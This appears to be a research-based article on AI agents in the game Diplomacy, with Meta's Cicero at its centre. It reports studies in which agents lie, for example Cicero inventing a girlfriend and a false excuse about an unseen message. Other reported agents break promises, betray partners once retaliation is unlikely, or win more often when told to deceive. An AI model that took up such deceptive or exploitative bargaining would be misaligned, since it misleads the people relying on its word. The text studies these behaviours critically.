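Zijlstra tells a similar story about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, the no-press agent, played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home supply centers, which players would usually take as an act of war, but then made up for it by building two fleets and repeatedly ordering its units to support his. Fleets can't move inland, so they were presumably less of a threat to Austria than armies would have been, and the support orders had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took them as an offer of friendship, but when he began to cooperate and left himself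 slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

He couldn't know whether the agent had been preparing the attack all along or just took an opportunity. Either way, he formed a false expectation even though nothing he read was false. Making an agent's messages truthful would not have prevented this, because Diplomacy players also communicate through their moves.

### Which standards Cicero met

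In their appendix, Park and colleagues discuss the traditional definition of lying, which is saying something you believe to be false so that the listener will believe it. Cicero's intent is the closest thing it has to a belief about its own next move. By that standard, it rarely lied about its current moves, and the team's claim largely holds. The appendix also gives the philosopher Roy Sorensen's broader definition of lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". The girlfriend and the unseen message count as lies by this definition, because nothing in Cicero corresponded to either.

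Cicero clearly failed Park and colleagues' requirement that a speaker uphold its commitments. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that this standard is too strict even for people. Suppose somebody agrees to share an apartment and is then offered a dream job in another city. Most of us would forgive them for backing out, provided they told the other person right away. A more reasonable rule is therefore to keep a promise or promptly say that you won't.

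Cicero failed this rule too, and its filters made matters worse. Hiding a plan from an enemy is ordinary play in Diplomacy, but it is different to hide one from a partner who is acting on your earlier promise, because your own words created the expectation. The value filter treated both cases the same. Exempting corrections of earlier promises from that filter would have brought Cicero closer to the standard, though it would probably have lowered its score.

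## Whether cooperation won the games, and what carries over

In 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland and three other institutions counted how often Cicero broke its word to people and tried to find out how much its conversation had contributed to its wins. They used the code that Meta had released, and in their paper, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, they thanked Lewis for his insights into Cicero's communication. They concluded that Cicero won through strategy and had not mastered the diplomatic side of the game.

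### Games against people who knew

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the other powers. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew they were facing a bot, and they had ten minutes to negotiate each turn instead of five.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games, or 59%, if all the players had been equally good. Luck alone would then give it 20 or more wins in about one of every hundred experiments like this. The result is still good evidence that Cicero was the stronger player, though not as strong as a win rate above 80% suggests. Cicero also averaged more supply centers than people did with each of the seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria, at 7.9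 to 1.0, and very small for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before anyone had written a message, and used Cicero's logged intents as its plans. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player said it would make a move and then didn't. A language parser extracted the moves from the messages so software could compare them with the orders.

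| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero tried to persuade others about as often as people did, in roughly 8% of messages, but it succeeded with people only half as often as human players did. Some of that gap may exist because players who suspected they were talking to a bot dismissed suggestions they would have taken from a person.

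Cicero kept its word more often than people did. The count of broken promises includes those a player made sincerely and then dropped without telling the partner, the habit Zijlstra described. However, the detector that produced the count was unreliable. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 broken commitments, and experts agreed with 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. In one error, Italy promised to retreat if another player dislodged its unit from Serbia, and the detector treated this as a promise to move to Serbia. The detector also missed false offers of alliance, because they name no particular move.

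The rates are also per message rather than per promise. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, so the extra messages could have lowered its rate. The study gives no sign that Cicero broke its word more often than people do. That weakens the charge that it systematically deceived people but doesn't settle it, because an invented girlfriend or a false claim not to have seen a message would not count as a broken commitment.

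Players still distrusted Cicero, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, against 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, and caught only five of the 45 deliberate lies that people told one another. By their own account, they also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of the messages they sent it, compared with 2% of those they sent to people. The researchers think players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge.

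This difference in treatment suggests that players often knew which opponents were bots. The study also measured this directly. By the end of a game, players' guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, which combines the share of bots they found with the share of their accusations that were right. This score is limited evidence because about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so a player who called everyone a bot would have scored about 0.8.

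The researchers also surveyed players about working with Cicero. In 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had enjoyed talking with the AIs, and only 14% agreed. The same share disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players. Meta's claim at launch that people often favored Cicero as a partner did not hold for these players, who knew that bots were in the game.

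### What conversation added

The researchers tested the value of conversation separately, in 180 games among copies of Cicero. Three of the seven copies in each game could send messages, while the other four played silently. In 60 games the three wrote normally, and in another 60 only their messages about moves got through. In the remaining 60, the recipients got random messages from old human games, matched to the two countries and the year.

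Copies of Cicero whose messages about moves got through did best, but they gained only 0.2 supply centers over copies that sent random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centers. The researchers took this as support for their view that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

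The effect of conversation looks small compared with the advantage of playing France, but that advantage comes from a better starting position and doesn't measure the value of tactics. The experiment could not show how much good planning was worth, because all seven copies used the same planner. The gain of 0.2 centers also doesn't measure the difference between a talking Cicero and a silent one, since the baseline was random messages.

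Copies of Cicero are also unusual partners. Each copy predicts the others with much the same models that they use to choose their moves, so it may already be able to predict much of what they would tell it. A person is harder to predict, so a conversation with one could help it more. The researchers planned five to ten further games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves. Those games would come closer to the experiment needed to resolve Gratch's doubt, in which a silent Cicero would play against people.

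The evidence suggests that Cicero was not very persuasive and that its messages made no measurable difference in games among copies of itself, but its conversation may still have helped it against people. Later work goes further than this and treats the question of what won the games as more or less settled. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites the study for the view that Cicero succeeded mainly through superior strategy. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to study negotiation in a simpler game, where planning matters less.

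### Reputation and revenge

Another objection, from 2022, is that Meta's league hid Cicero's weaknesses as a partner. The games were short and anonymous, so Cicero never acquired a reputation. Its opponents also had to consider that a player they betrayed might spend the rest of the game taking revenge, as people sometimes do. Cicero seldom did this, because its planner looked for the best result for Cicero. Other people's habit of retaliating therefore protected Cicero, even though it seldom sacrificed its own results to retaliate.

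A player who recognized Cicero could therefore betray it and expect to be forgiven fairly soon. They could also check its plans by asking every turn, since it was usually honest about its current moves. Cicero's developers acknowledged the underlying limitation, which was that it considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the course of a game.

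The 2024 games partly test this objection. These players knew about the bot and lied to it more often, yet Cicero still won most of the games, so exploiting it was evidently harder than the objection implies. But anyone who fooled one copy usually had three or four more to deal with, and players had no record of betrayals in earlier games. People who played against a recognizable Cicero every week would have a better chance of learning its habits.

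Some observers drew the more hopeful lesson that if a largely honest agent can do well in Diplomacy, which rewards conquest, cooperation should be even more useful in ordinary life, where people have to deal with each other again. Vice similarly reported that honesty is more common and more useful among high-level human players, because alliances let them make longer plans.

But Cicero played among people who might punish a traitor, so its results can't show whether honesty would help a player if nobody punished betrayal. DeepMind tested that directly in its work on Diplomacy.

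### Agreements that agents can enforce

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, replaced conversation with formal contracts covering the next turn. They started from no-press agents that had first imitated people and then improved through reinforcement learning. They gave these agents two protocols for making deals:

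- **Mutual Proposal:** Two agents can agree only to keep the peace. Neither may attack the other's units, enter the other's supply centers or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it.
- **Propose-Choose:** Each agent can offer every other agent a contract that specifies all the moves both of them will make. It then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and the contract takes effect if both parties pick it.

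The agents judged a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. They looked for deals with a high Nash product, which is the two sides' gains over having no deal, multiplied together. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 7 and 1 have a product of only 7, so the method favors deals that the other side has a reason to accept.

When contracts were binding, DeepMind's agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. With peace contracts alone, they won up to 1.56 times as often. So communication can help a lot even among copies of the same agent, though it had only a tiny effect in the Cicero experiment. A likely reason for the difference is that DeepMind's agents searched for deals that helped both sides and then had to keep them, whereas Cicero's messages were not binding.

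Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated ones, called Conditional Deviators, assumed that their partner would keep the agreement and chose the move that best exploited this. When broken contracts went unpunished, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

The researchers tried two defenses. One type of agent stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract with it. A harsher type, which Bachrach and Kramár describe as "an opponent with a grudge", kept its own contracts but changed its goal after a betrayal. It then chose moves to maximize

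V(self) − α·V(traitor), with α = 1

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning. Lowering the traitor's chances became as important to it as raising its own. When most players behaved like this, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

A final type of agent learned to delay betrayal until the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six agents that punished betrayal, it kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than they did. With peace contracts, it first betrayed another player at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. Kramár and colleagues note that people also tend to keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

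These results support the hopeful lesson only where enough players are willing to punish betrayal. That willingness is not guaranteed, because punishing betrayal also hurts the player who does it, and an agent that is still learning may stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues suggest repeated games and reputation systems as further safeguards.

They did not test play with people or use natural language. A formal contract makes a breach obvious, but in English, the detector from the 2024 study was wrong about half the time when it reported a broken commitment. An agent that relied on it to decide whom to punish would often attack an innocent partner.

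### General-purpose language models at the board

Cicero needed a specially trained planner, but general-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy from a written description of the board. Duffy and colleagues built a test system that lets them do this without training on the game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally scored higher, although between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

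Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. The rate was highest for promises to support another unit or join an attack, at about 60% to 78%. These shares of promises aren't directly comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of messages. Some promises may also have been broken through incompetence, since models that hadn't been trained on the game often wrote invalid support orders.

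In another experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile neighbors, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The success of apologies recalls Cicero's excuse about the unseen message, though here the recipients were machines. Duffy and colleagues did not test play with people and leave that to future work.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in about 4,000 human games. Talking about specific moves correlated most strongly with gaining supply centers (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Winners used more of these tactics than losers, even when they held the same number of centers. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, since a player whose alliances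 are going well may have more to talk about.

They then gave three models the context of 1,000 human negotiations and asked them to write the next reply. The models fell short of people particularly in reassuring their partners and expressing personal opinions. Training on messages from successful human players brought the models' style closer to that of people, but those two gaps remained. The models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. They never played a game with people, so it is unknown whether writing more like a person would have made them better partners.

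The best recent evidence on play with people comes from a simplified relative of Risk, designed by O'Neill and colleagues, in which four players negotiate privately and race to complete secret objectives. In each of 82 games, one person faced three language models. People won 41.5% of the time, while a mixed group of models won 22.0% from the same starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human result.

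O'Neill and colleagues also compared agents that could and could not negotiate, a kind of comparison that is missing for Cicero. In games among models, an agent that could negotiate won 22.2% of the time, compared with 12.3% for one that could not and 16.7% for one told to deal with only one partner. Negotiation nearly doubled the win rate, though the game was designed to make it matter. But telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7%, more than any other instruction the researchers tried. As in DeepMind's experiments, the incentive to cooperate was not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

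### Negotiations outside the game

O'Neill and colleagues introduce their work by imagining a G20 summit where AI agents bargain alongside human diplomats. Commercial bargaining would be an easier place to start. A court can enforce a signed contract, so a company's negotiating agent would have a task closer to the one in DeepMind's first experiment, where agents only had to find good deals. States have no comparable court for most of their promises, so an agent negotiating for a government would need abilities that Cicero lacked. It would have to remember commitments over years, judge whether the other side had broken them, and respond without punishing honest mistakes.

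Mediation would depend more on trust than on winning. A mediator helps two sides find terms that both can accept, and piKL's ability to predict what each would do might be useful for that. But both sides have to believe what the mediator tells them. People marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as human messages, even though it appeared to keep its word more often. An honest machine could therefore fail as a mediator because people do not trust it. Hiding that it is a machine, as Meta did in the league, would hardly be acceptable in a real dispute.

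An agent that bargains for somebody else must also take the right risks. Dharna and colleagues note that Cicero and Diplodocus pursued the best average result, while experienced people often give up some of that average for more consistent outcomes. Zijlstra gives an example from no-press play, in which Diplodocus, as Germany, built mainly fleets and relied on France not to attack its weak western border. He suspects that this opening would improve his own average, but he won't use it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could otherwise have done well in. Someone negotiating a salary or a peace agreement may get only one attempt, so they have even more reason to refuse such a gamble.
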